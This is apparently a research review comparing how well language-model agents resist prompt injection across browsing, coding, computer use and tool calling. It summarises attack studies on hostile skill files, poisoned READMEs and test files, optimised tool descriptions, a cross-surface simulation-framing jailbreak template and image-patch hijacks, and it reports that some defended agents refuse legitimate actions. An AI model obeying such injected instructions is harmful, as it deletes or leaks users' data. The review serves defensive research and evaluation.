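Saban's claim about training also relies on the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found that the share of browser scenarios its attacker could break fell from 49.36% to 1.29% between the two models. Saban calls this improvement specific to browsing. But SkillBench has no results for Sonnet 4.5, so Saban can't tell whether Sonnet 4.6 resists hostile skills better than Sonnet 4.5 did.

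The same system card shows that Sonnet 4.6 also improved greatly in coding. With extended reasoning off, as in the browser figures above, the share of coding scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell from 87.5% to 7.5%. Stronger attackers later did far better against Sonnet 4.6 on both surfaces, so neither improvement was as complete as it first looked.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can resist injection well while browsing and poorly while coding. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all of Saban's browser attacks but were highly vulnerable to some hostile skill files. A company that relied on the browser result to deploy either model as a coding agent with third-party skills would have been badly mistaken. The results can't show whether the models' ranking carries over, because both scored zero in the browser. They also don't show that coding is generally the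 weaker surface.

### How coding can look both safer and more dangerous

In Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.6, injection attempts succeeded more often in browsing than in coding, both in February and later against stronger attackers. Saban found that attempts against the same model succeeded more often in coding. These results are compatible because Anthropic's later browser attacks were much stronger than Saban's, and because the two coding tests probably measured different weaknesses.

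Anthropic describes its coding test as prompt injection in coding environments and doesn't mention skill files, so a model could have a low attack success rate on that test and a high one on skill files. Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar contrast. Anthropic's adaptive attacker succeeded in less than 1% of its coding attempts against this model. But when Schmotz and colleagues put instructions in skill files to do plainly harmful things, such as deleting the user's files, 15.9% of attacks succeeded, even though their attacks did not adapt to the model.

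Their results also support Saban's finding that current models are often vulnerable to hostile skills. They tested each model in its developer's own coding harness, and the same kind of plainly harmful instruction succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, 46.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18.3% against GPT-5.2 and 8.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate. They did not test Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and ran no browser test, so they replicate only half of Saban's comparison.

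Other researchers have tested GPT-5.4 in coding harnesses with different kinds of attack. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-stealing code in 20 real software projects and asked the agent to work on them. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 injections of a more conventional kind, placed in emails, files and web pages.

| Test of GPT-5.4 | Where the hostile content was | Attack success rate |
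|---|---|---|
| Saban, best method | Skill file | 79% |
| Zhu and colleagues, running a project's tests | Test file | 45.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, installing a project | Configuration file | 24.9% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Emails, files and web pages | 23.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, adding a feature | Test file | 14.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, fixing a bug | Test file | 8.6% |

GPT-5.4 did worse in each of these tests than in Saban's main browser test. This makes it less likely that the skill-file result was a fluke, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is more robust in browsing, because none of these studies used comparable browser attacks.

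Robustness also varies widely within coding. Zhu and colleagues used the same model, harness and projects for each task, and attacks succeeded more than five times as often when the agent was running tests as when it was fixing bugs. They suggest that an agent asked to run tests executes the test files without inspecting them, while an agent fixing a bug reads the code more selectively and is less likely to run the poisoned part. Most prompt injections depend on getting the model to follow a hostile instruction, but these attacks can succeed just because the agent runs a file as part of its job. Resistance to hostile instructions might therefore not help much against them.

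Handwritten attacks on coding agents can also fail completely. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed them with simulated tools. None succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, although a small, fast model in the same test followed about one in five. The zeros partly reflect runs that returned no answer, which kept the user safe but left the work undone. This happened in 22 of the 43 runs for Opus 5.5 and 16 for Sonnet 5.5. These models are also newer than the ones Saban tested. Still, this result on its own could make coding look like the safe surface, as Saban's zero does for browsing.

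### One model in several coding harnesses

For robustness to carry over from browsing to coding in general, it would have to be fairly stable across coding harnesses. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this indirectly by running one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, in simulations of five coding products, each built from the product's leaked system prompt and tool definitions. The hostile text was in a tool's description and was meant to make the agent run a malicious command whatever the user had asked for.

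Xie and colleagues compared handwritten descriptions with ones that an automated system had optimised separately for each product. Each rate comes from 100 tests.

| Simulated product | Handwritten attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 35% | 95% |
| Cursor | 38% | 92% |
| Trae | 78% | 89% |
| Copilot | 78% | 85% |
| Windsurf | 20% | 73% |

With the handwritten attack, Copilot and Trae were about four times as vulnerable as Windsurf, even though they used the same model. With the optimised attack, the differences were smaller and Cline was the most vulnerable. Windsurf was the least vulnerable to both attacks, but the order of the others depended on the attack. The optimised column also compares the harnesses less directly, because each harness faced a different attack text.

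The optimised attacks worked much better when the attacker knew the system prompt. In a version of the experiment that trained the attacker less, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time on average with the prompt and 20% without it. Without the prompt, the rates ranged from 0% in Windsurf to 61% in Cline. A harness can therefore look safe because its prompt is secret, and it loses that protection if the prompt leaks.

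The simulations recorded only the model's first response and did not run any commands. When Xie and colleagues tried the attacks on the real products, the optimised ones succeeded 50% of the time on average. The handwritten ones succeeded 2% of the time, down from 50% in the simulations. The optimised attacks also did worse than in the simulations, which Xie and colleagues attribute partly to defences in the products that the simulations lacked. If they are right, the simulations are better evidence of how a system prompt affects a model than of how safe any product is.

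*CARI* (2026), which tested attacks that inject text while a coding agent is working, also found lower attack success rates in commercial products. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacks succeeded 98.0% of the time in mini-swe-agent, a small open-source harness, and 58.7% of the time in Claude Code. Against GPT-5.4-mini, they succeeded 84.7% of the time in mini-swe-agent and 61.3% of the time in OpenAI's Codex.

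Success rates behind these averages varied widely by attack. Attacks that collected the computer's IP address succeeded every time in every harness, while attacks that changed file permissions never succeeded in Claude Code or Codex. The attacks that became less effective were the ones with openly security-sensitive commands or file paths. The products may therefore have been reacting to suspicious wording, and an attacker might achieve the same goal by describing it differently.

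Bagmar and Saraf (2026) compare harnesses more closely in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They asked agents to set up software projects whose documentation included instructions to download packages from an untrusted source. Following the documentation was part of the task, so the agents had no reason to think they were disobeying the user. An agent counted as catching the attack only if it avoided or flagged the source before installing anything.

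The next test kept the model and the attack the same and changed only the harness. When the untrusted source was a server on the user's own computer, the agent caught the attack in all 10 runs in one harness but in only 9 of 30 in the other. When the source was an external website, the agent caught the attack in none of 10 runs in the first harness and in all 10 in the second. Even within coding, someone who tested only one of these attacks would have chosen the worse harness for the other.

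## Where has robustness been shown to carry over?

Robustness varies with the harness, the entry point and the wording of an attack, but the variation is partly predictable. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by similar proportions in coding, computer use and browsing, and Sakib and colleagues could usually predict a model's weaker entry point in one task suite from its results in three others. More direct evidence that robustness carries over comes from a competition that covered three surfaces, and from defences that protected agents in environments not used in training.

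### One competition, three surfaces

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues allows a fairer comparison of surfaces than Anthropic's system cards do, because the same pool of people attacked every surface under the same rules. It had 18 scenarios in tool calling, 15 in coding and 8 in computer use. In each, the attacker knew which harmful action to aim for and controlled a single piece of text that the agent would read. The organisers hid the models' names and asked vendors to switch off any protective filters, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

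Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates may be slightly low, because only attempts submitted for judging could count as successes, and participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts.

The next table gives the rates by surface for all models together and for the highest- and lowest-ranked models. The coding figures for those two models are upper limits. Each model's rates on the other two surfaces were above its overall rate, so its coding rate must be below it.

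| Surface | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 4.82% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Coding | 2.51% | about 0.5% at most | about 8.5% at most |

Attack success rates varied much more between models than between surfaces. Attacks succeeded about twice as often in tool calling as in coding, but about 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's rate was far below the average on all three surfaces, and even its worst rate was a small fraction of Gemini's rates in tool calling and computer use. Gemini would still have had the highest attack success rate if the competition had left out computer use, where it was weakest.

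The most and least robust models therefore largely kept their positions in the ranking across surfaces. This is weak evidence about the order of the models in between, some of which had very similar overall rates, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they have no computer-use results.

Most models were also weakest on the same surface, tool calling. Dziemian and colleagues report Opus 4.5 as the only exception, although Gemini is another according to their own figures. If robustness on each surface were a separate skill, the weakest surface should have varied more between models. But the tool-calling scenarios may have been easier to attack. Some of the tool outputs were simulated, while the coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which may have been more like the models' safety training.

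This objection matters less for the ranking of models, because they all faced the same scenarios on a given surface. Uneven effort is a bigger concern for the ranking, since participants chose their own targets and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. But most models had a similar number of attackers, and that number had no clear relation to a model's ASR. The models also differed in their reasoning settings, and Gemini was one of only three that used extended reasoning, which can help or hurt depending on the surface.

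Opus 4.5 was weaker in computer use than in coding both in the competition and in Anthropic's own tests. But the gap was far larger in Anthropic's tests (28.0% in computer use against 0.3% in coding). It may therefore be easier to predict from another test which surface a model is weaker on than how weak it is there.

Persistent attackers broke even the most robust model, Opus 4.5, in 13 of the 37 main competition scenarios (35.1%), after an average of about 325 attempts per scenario. They broke Gemini in all 37. The reported rates exclude four trial scenarios.

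### Attacks that worked on more than one surface

If two surfaces share a weakness, one attack should work on both with little change. To look for such attacks, Dziemian and colleagues converted each successful attack in a curated set into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped attacks whose lists were nearly identical. Five groups covered at least three scenarios each.

The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. Versions of it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. No surface had more than 18 scenarios, so the template must have worked on at least two surfaces. A model that learns to recognise the template on one surface might therefore be safer on another, though the competition did not test this.

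The template's 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of nine models with 21 scenarios. The search covered only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the template failed. Attempts that used any kind of simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the competition's average. One participant wrote all 63 attacks, so the range of scenarios may partly reflect that person's persistence in trying the same idea everywhere.

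Other results suggest that each surface also has its own weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 broad strategies and listed the three most successful on each surface. The lists had only one strategy in common. They point out that attackers usually have different goals on different surfaces, such as running a command in a repository or clicking a button on a screen. The strategies' overall success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%, so small differences could have changed which ones made the top three.

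Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether the competition's attacks transferred between models by rerunning 2,679 successful ones against all the models. The 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less robust model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. We would expect this pattern if some models were more robust in general. But the results combine all three surfaces, so they can't show whether the pattern holds on each one.

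### Model family predicts robustness better than capability

The competition gives little evidence that more capable models are more robust across surfaces. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that ASR falls in step with every rise in capability. With so few models, a correlation that strong could easily occur by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%.

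The developer seemed to matter more. All three Claude models and both GPT-5 models had low rates, even though the Claude models differed in capability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its general capability. This would help explain why robustness carries over to some extent, because the changes a developer's training makes to a model are present on every surface.

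The conclusion is plausible, but the sample is small. The 13 models came from nine developers, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had more than one model in the competition. For the other six, the effect of the model family can't be separated from the quirks of a single model. Capability may still matter within a family. Opus 4.5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.5, which was more robust than Haiku 4.5, and the more capable of Amazon's two Nova models was more robust than the other.

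### Training that protects agents in new environments

Differences between model families suggest that training matters, but they don't show what kind of training produces robustness that carries over. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by training models on one set of tool-calling tasks and attacking them in others.

Their method needs no examples written by people. A frozen copy of the model generates a small task with some records, three to six tools, a user's request and a program that checks whether the agent has fulfilled the request. The copy then tries to solve the task, and the researchers discard the task if the solution fails the check. For the remaining tasks, the copy writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. Each model produces 10,000 solved tasks this way.

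A second copy of the model then trains on these tasks, about half of them with injections. Its goal is to respond to a task with an injection exactly as the frozen copy responded to the clean one. For each word fragment *i* in the original response, the training minimises

D(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's probabilities for the next fragment given the clean text, and *p*ᵢ is the trained copy's probabilities given either the clean text or the version with the injection. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The training therefore penalises any change that an injection makes to the agent's behaviour, whatever the injection asks for. It also penalises changes to behaviour on clean tasks, which helps to preserve the agent's usefulness.

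Dhouib and colleagues tested the trained models on three existing benchmarks, AgentDojo, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, and some of its tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with injections meant to cause direct harm or steal data. The comparison method, SecAlign++, trains a model to prefer answers to the user's instruction over answers to an injected one.

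| Model | Benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR, SecAlign++ | ASR, RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | InjecAgent | 26.7% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDojo | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDyn | 17.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 5.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
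| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDyn | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The table leaves out InjecAgent for Gemma and Qwen because attacks there succeeded at most 1% of the time even without a defence. RAISED cut the ASR by more than 80% in every row, which is good evidence that an improvement can carry over to new tasks, tools and injections. The particular training tasks weren't essential. When the researchers applied the same objective to an existing set of tool-calling conversations, Gemma's ASR fell to 1.1% on AgentDojo and 2.1% on AgentDyn.

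With SecAlign++, robustness carried over from even less similar training data. Each training example pairs a single instruction with a piece of text, and none involves a tool, yet the trained models were much harder to attack as tool-calling agents. This result depends partly on the harness, because SecAlign++ trains the model to treat text in a specially marked part of the prompt as data, and the researchers had to put tool outputs there. A harness that doesn't mark untrusted text the same way might lose much of the benefit.

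Neither result shows that robustness carries over from one surface to another. All three benchmarks test text-based tool calling, including the GitHub tasks in AgentDyn, and none requires an agent to interpret a screenshot. The attacks were also static, meaning nobody adapted them to the trained models. Dhouib and colleagues did try an adaptive attacker, but in most configurations it never succeeded, so it had no feedback to learn from. They rightly don't count its failures as evidence of robustness.

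One reason for caution is that Meta's SecAlign 70B, which its developers had trained specifically to resist injection, did not reach the level of the Claude and GPT-5 models in the competition, where people could keep revising their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models, which they describe as generally less robust than the others. The training may still have helped, since the competition didn't include the same model without it.

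A defence's side effects can also differ between environments. With SecAlign++, the share of ordinary tasks that Gemma completed fell from 84.5% to 77.3% on AgentDojo and from 61.7% to 45.6% on AgentDyn. With RAISED, it fell by less than two percentage points on each. Dhouib and colleagues noticed that some defended models had become less likely to act on anything in a tool's output, even when the user's task required it. For example, a model asked to change a password would stop and ask the user for a verification code that it could have read in the inbox. This may explain the larger loss on AgentDyn, where tasks rely more on instructions from third parties.

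Training Nemotron with SecAlign++ for twice as long lowered its attack success rate on AgentDojo, which tests tool calling, from 4.0% to 0.7%. But its score on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Its score on another programming test hardly changed, so the model may not have lost coding ability in general. A developer who checked only tool calling would still have missed the drop on MBPP.

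### Separating instructions from data by design

A defence that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack should work more consistently across surfaces. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, is one such defence. It uses one language model to plan the agent's actions and another to process the untrusted material.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the planning model turns the user's request into a short program that specifies which tools to use, in what order and with what information. The reading model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

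Suppose a user asks the agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Anna's latest email. The planning model writes a program that fetches the email, has the reading model extract the address, fetches the minutes and sends them. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the agent doesn't delete them, because the program has no step that deletes anything.

But an attacker who controls the email could still replace Anna's address with another one. The program would then carry out the user's request, but with the wrong address. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. In this case, a policy could block the program from sending confidential minutes to an address that isn't on the list of permitted readers.

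The guarantee is therefore that untrusted text can't change the agent's plan or cause a transfer of information that the policies forbid. Someone still has to write policies strict enough to block the attacker's address but loose enough to let the agent do legitimate work.

The guarantee doesn't cover some attacks. A hostile product review might still cause the reading model to put the word "banana" in a summary, because the summary is a value and changing it doesn't change the plan. The planning model also needs descriptions of the available tools, so a poisoned description could presumably mislead it unless the harness accepts tools only from trusted developers.

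On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections while keeping task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was substantially more secure than filtering tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. These results are for tool calling, where the planning model can often write a plan before reading any untrusted data. For example, it can plan to find an address and send a file to it without seeing the address.

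Computer use is harder to plan in advance. An agent operating a desktop usually chooses each click after looking at the current screen, which may contain the attacker's text. A planning model that isn't allowed to see the screen has to anticipate which windows and buttons will appear. Foerster and colleagues extended the approach to this surface in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Coding can raise the same difficulty, because an agent fixing a bug often can't decide what to do next until it has read an error message or someone else's code.

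With a defence of this kind, the protection may carry over between surfaces even when the agent's usefulness doesn't. If the interpreter controls every action and the planning model never reads untrusted material, hostile text can't rewrite the plan on any surface. Whether the agent can still do its job depends on how much of the task it can plan without reading that material, so the modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo is a poor guide to the loss in computer use or coding. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

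### Weakness can spread too

A model that can learn a general habit of resisting injections can also learn a general habit of obeying them. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenClaw that keep learning from their users' feedback. OpenClaw is the personal assistant that Wei and colleagues attacked.

During the learning phase, the user asked the agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, and praised the agent when it did. Carrying out the task was legitimate because the user had authorised it. In the test phase, the user asked only for a report or summary of new content, in which a third party had placed a similar task. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that task.

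Some agents learned through reinforcement learning, which changed the model itself. For the others, a separate language model read each conversation and wrote reusable skills, which the harness later added to the agent's prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with the learning material in three different orders. The table shows the mean ASR over five tasks involving files, email and Slack.

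| How the agent learned | Model | Before learning | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Written skills | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% | 39.0% | 68.0% |
| Written skills | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
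| Written skills | GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| Written skills | Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% | 16.7% | 39.2% |

The mean attack success rate rose in every case, but how much it rose depended heavily on the order. Reinforcement learning raised it by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points in the first order, which the paper's headline figures come from, but by only 0.7 to 10.8 points in the other two. Written skills had a larger and more consistent effect, though it also varied a great deal for individual models.

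Wang and colleagues argue that the agents learned to carry out tasks they found in content, but not that this was acceptable only because the user had permitted it. Controlled tests with written skills support this explanation. On one of the file tasks, praise for carrying out embedded tasks raised Qwen's ASR from 0% to 35.8%. Adding ordinary reading requests, with no embedded task, left it at 35.0%. When the added material instead contained embedded tasks and the user praised the agent for leaving them alone, the ASR was 5.8%.

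The habit spread well beyond the original wording. Two versions of Qwen that had learned from plainly worded tasks in text files also followed instructions in a code comment, which neither had done before learning. The version trained with reinforcement learning did so in 37.5% of tests, and the version using written skills did so in 57.5%. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen seven of the learned skills and put harmful instructions, such as to delete files or invent calendar events, in Slack posts. Qwen carried them out in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. The researchers chose these instructions through an initial screening, so the rate may be higher than for harmful instructions in general.

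The spread had limits. An injection disguised as a system message succeeded 55.0% of the time after reinforcement learning but never with the written skills, even though those skills left the agent vulnerable to ordinary requests. The main experiment also tested each agent only on the kind of task it had learned from, so it does not show whether an agent that has learned to obey instructions in files would also obey those in Slack messages, let alone those it reads in a web browser.

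Good lessons, like bad ones, could spread. Across the three orders, four of the 60 sets of written skills included a rule to ask the user before following an instruction found in content. Agents with those sets carried out none of the injected tasks and still completed at least 94.4% of the authorised ones.

### Ordinary faults and rewording

Most agents will encounter broken tools and oddly worded requests far more often than hostile text. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how 15 models handled such problems on two benchmarks, deliberately leaving out adversarial attacks.

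They distinguish three kinds of robustness. An agent has fault robustness if it copes with problems such as a tool that times out or returns an error. It has environment robustness if it copes with harmless changes to its surroundings, such as a different date format or a renamed field. It has prompt robustness if it does equally well when the user words the same request differently. For each kind, the score is

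R = min(accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 72% when tools fail would score 0.9. This is a matched comparison because the same agent does the same tasks under different conditions.

Of the three measures, environment robustness is the closest to a change of surface, because it alters the agent's surroundings but not the meaning of the task. But renaming a field is a much smaller change than replacing a set of tools with a screen and a mouse, so an agent that handles renamed fields perfectly could still struggle with the screen and mouse.

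An agent can also have equal scores on two surfaces but complete very different shares of its tasks. If the same agent normally completed 40% of its tasks on another surface and 36% when tools failed, it would again score 0.9. Its robustness to faults would have carried over in the sense that it lost the same proportion of its successes, but it would fail most of its tasks on that surface.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. Their overall measure of reliability also includes how consistent an agent is from run to run and how well it predicts its own failures. The leading developers' models scored close together on that measure, whereas the most and least robust models in the injection competition were far apart. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, but the contrast suggests that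 a developer can lead in resisting hostile text without a similar lead in coping with ordinary faults.

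## Why would robustness hold on one surface and fail on another?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why robustness differs between surfaces. Some concern the model, such as what its training covered, and others concern the product around it or the way people test it. Several causes can operate at once, and many published results fit more than one explanation. The easiest way to tell the explanations apart is to compare their predictions for what would happen if a developer or tester changed one thing.

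### Training that covers some attacks better than others

Saban thinks the gap between browsing and coding probably comes from uneven training, with many examples of hostile web pages and few of hostile skill files. If so, a model should resist the attacks its training covered and fail against others that do the same harm. Adding examples from the neglected surface should close the gap.

Saban infers the imbalance from the amount of public research on each surface, citing three benchmarks as signs of heavy work on browsing. But a public benchmark isn't training data, and two of the three don't fit the argument well, because AgentDojo tests tool calling and BrowserART tests malicious users rather than injection.

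*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more direct signs of uneven coverage. The researchers planted instructions in README files, which explain how to install a software project, and gave the files to a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions to copy a private file to an outside server by typed command succeeded in 34 of 42 trials, while instructions to email the file to an outsider succeeded in only 8 of 42. The file leaves the machine either way, but the agent refused more often to email it. The researchers suggest that training had taught the agent to see risk in messages to other people but not in file operations.

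Another sign comes from *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the screenshot benchmark that Saban partly reran. Its 306 cases use imitations of five websites. The hostile text is in a pop-up on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in a message on Messenger and in email. The table shows how often agents completed the attacker's task.

| Model | Kind of agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
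|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | Browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

All six browser agents in the study started on the attacker's task in at least 94% of cases when the text was in a pop-up, and less often when it was in a message. In Saban's rerun with newer models, messages worked better than pop-ups. Training against pop-ups, which were a well-known attack by then, could explain the reversal. But the rerun was small, and it changed the harness as well as the models.

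There is also evidence that training can generalize beyond its examples. The RAISED method protected agents on tool-calling tasks it had not trained on, and *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to resist injections in users' messages also resisted similar ones in an AI's messages in another domain. Uneven training across surfaces may therefore leave a smaller gap in robustness than the number of examples for each surface would suggest. A developer could measure the effect of uneven training by training copies of one model on different mixtures of surfaces and attacking all the copies in the same way.

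### Text, page structure and pixels

A coding agent reads text, a browser agent may read a page's underlying structure, and a computer-use agent often works from screenshots. If the form of the input affects robustness, moving the same instructions from text to an image should change how often a model follows them.

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a matched comparison. Six models were asked questions about 191 documents, supplied either as text or as images of the pages, with the same hostile command in both versions. The system prompt told the models to treat the document as untrusted. One command asked for an extra line after the answer, and another asked the model to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

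| Model | Extra line, text | Extra line, image | Replaced answer, text | Replaced answer, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 5% | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 0% | 30% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 47% | 31% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

Every model obeyed the extra-line command less often when the command appeared in an image. The drop varied by model and command, so a tester who tried only that command would have thought Qwen was nearly safe with images.

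Difficulty reading the images explains only part of the drop. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to copy out the extra-line command from the image, it succeeded 91% of the time, but it obeyed the command only 38% of the time. GPT-5-nano copied out about half of these commands and obeyed none. For Qwen, the researchers also replaced the images with text extracted by a character-recognition program. Despite the program's mistakes, Qwen obeyed 42% of the commands in this text, compared with 1% of those in the images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with harmless instructions. Six models followed an instruction almost every time, as text or as an image, provided nothing else in the prompt conflicted with it.

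The experiments on Qwen's internal workings suggest that it also processes text and image commands differently. When Liu and colleagues stopped the rest of the model from using the part of the input that held the command, Qwen never obeyed text commands but still obeyed image commands almost as often as before. It stopped obeying image commands only when the researchers blocked the whole page, apparently because the part of the model that processes images had spread the command across the page. A defence that finds and isolates hostile words in text might therefore fail on a screenshot, although the researchers did not test such a defence.

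These tests used question answering without tools, so they may not predict how an agent would behave. Their results also suggest that images protect a model. But computer use was Claude Opus 4.5's weakest surface in Anthropic's tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. If images do protect a model, something else about computer use must have outweighed that protection.

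Some attacks exist only in images. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small image patches to steer agents that read screenshots. Across 600 trials with five openly available models, 20.3% of the attacks led to the attacker's intended action in the real environment. A text-only coding agent can't encounter this attack, so its test results don't measure resistance to it.

### Content that is supposed to give instructions

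Malicious instructions in skill files are hard to defend against because the agent is meant to follow most of what those files say. Other documents can pose the same problem. Suppose a request to send a project's configuration file to an outside address appears in three places.

| Where the request appears | The user's task | Could it be legitimate? | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Summarise an article | Almost never, since the user only wants information | None, because the summary doesn't need it |
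| Code comment | Fix a bug | Sometimes, if the comment records how the team releases its software | Usually small, because the fix rarely depends on it |
| Setup document | Install the project by following the document | Often, if the project has to register with an outside service | The installation may fail |

The best response depends on the chance *p* that the request is hostile, the harm *H* if the agent obeys a hostile request, and the cost *C* of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better on average when

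*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

On the web page, *C* is zero, so the agent should refuse if there is any chance of harm. For the setup document, suppose obeying a hostile request is 100 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. The agent should then refuse if *p* is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. If only one such request in 500 is hostile and the agent can't tell which, it does better on average by obeying them all, but then every attack succeeds. It could interrupt the user to ask, but the user would need to know whether the address is genuine.

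Bagmar and Saraf note that real setup documents commonly direct installers to an additional package source. Human reviewers treat these instructions as normal, and projects often accept documentation changes automatically. An agent that refused every such instruction would fail to install many legitimate projects.

Kao and colleagues found that both software and people struggled to detect instructions planted in hostile READMEs. None of the 12 rule-based scanners and six language models they tested caught these READMEs reliably without also flagging too many harmless ones. They asked 15 people to review three READMEs each for clarity, and nobody identified the planted instructions as suspicious. The reviewers weren't looking for attacks, so a security review might have done better.

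If robustness depends on the role of the content, a setup document should be dangerous on any surface where the agent is meant to follow it. Kao and colleagues gave hostile READMEs to four agent systems, including one built for browsing, and all four tried to carry out the instructions. This result and the high success rates of hostile skill files both fit the prediction, but Kao and colleagues did not run a matching test with ordinary web pages.

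### Harmful actions that resemble the job

An attacker's instruction to send a message stands out less when the agent's job is to send messages, so changing the user's task should change the attack success rate even on the same surface.

Cao and colleagues tested this in email with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the user asked the agent to reply to emails, it started on the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases, compared with 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Both tasks used the same inbox, but the results come from one model on one site.

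Resemblance between the user's task and the attacker's doesn't fully explain the BBC News results. The user's task was to summarise the day's news, which has little in common with uploading private files. As the resemblance theory predicts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 started on the attacker's task in only 19.4% of cases as a computer-use agent. But with the same kind of user task, all six browser agents did so in at least 94.7% of cases.

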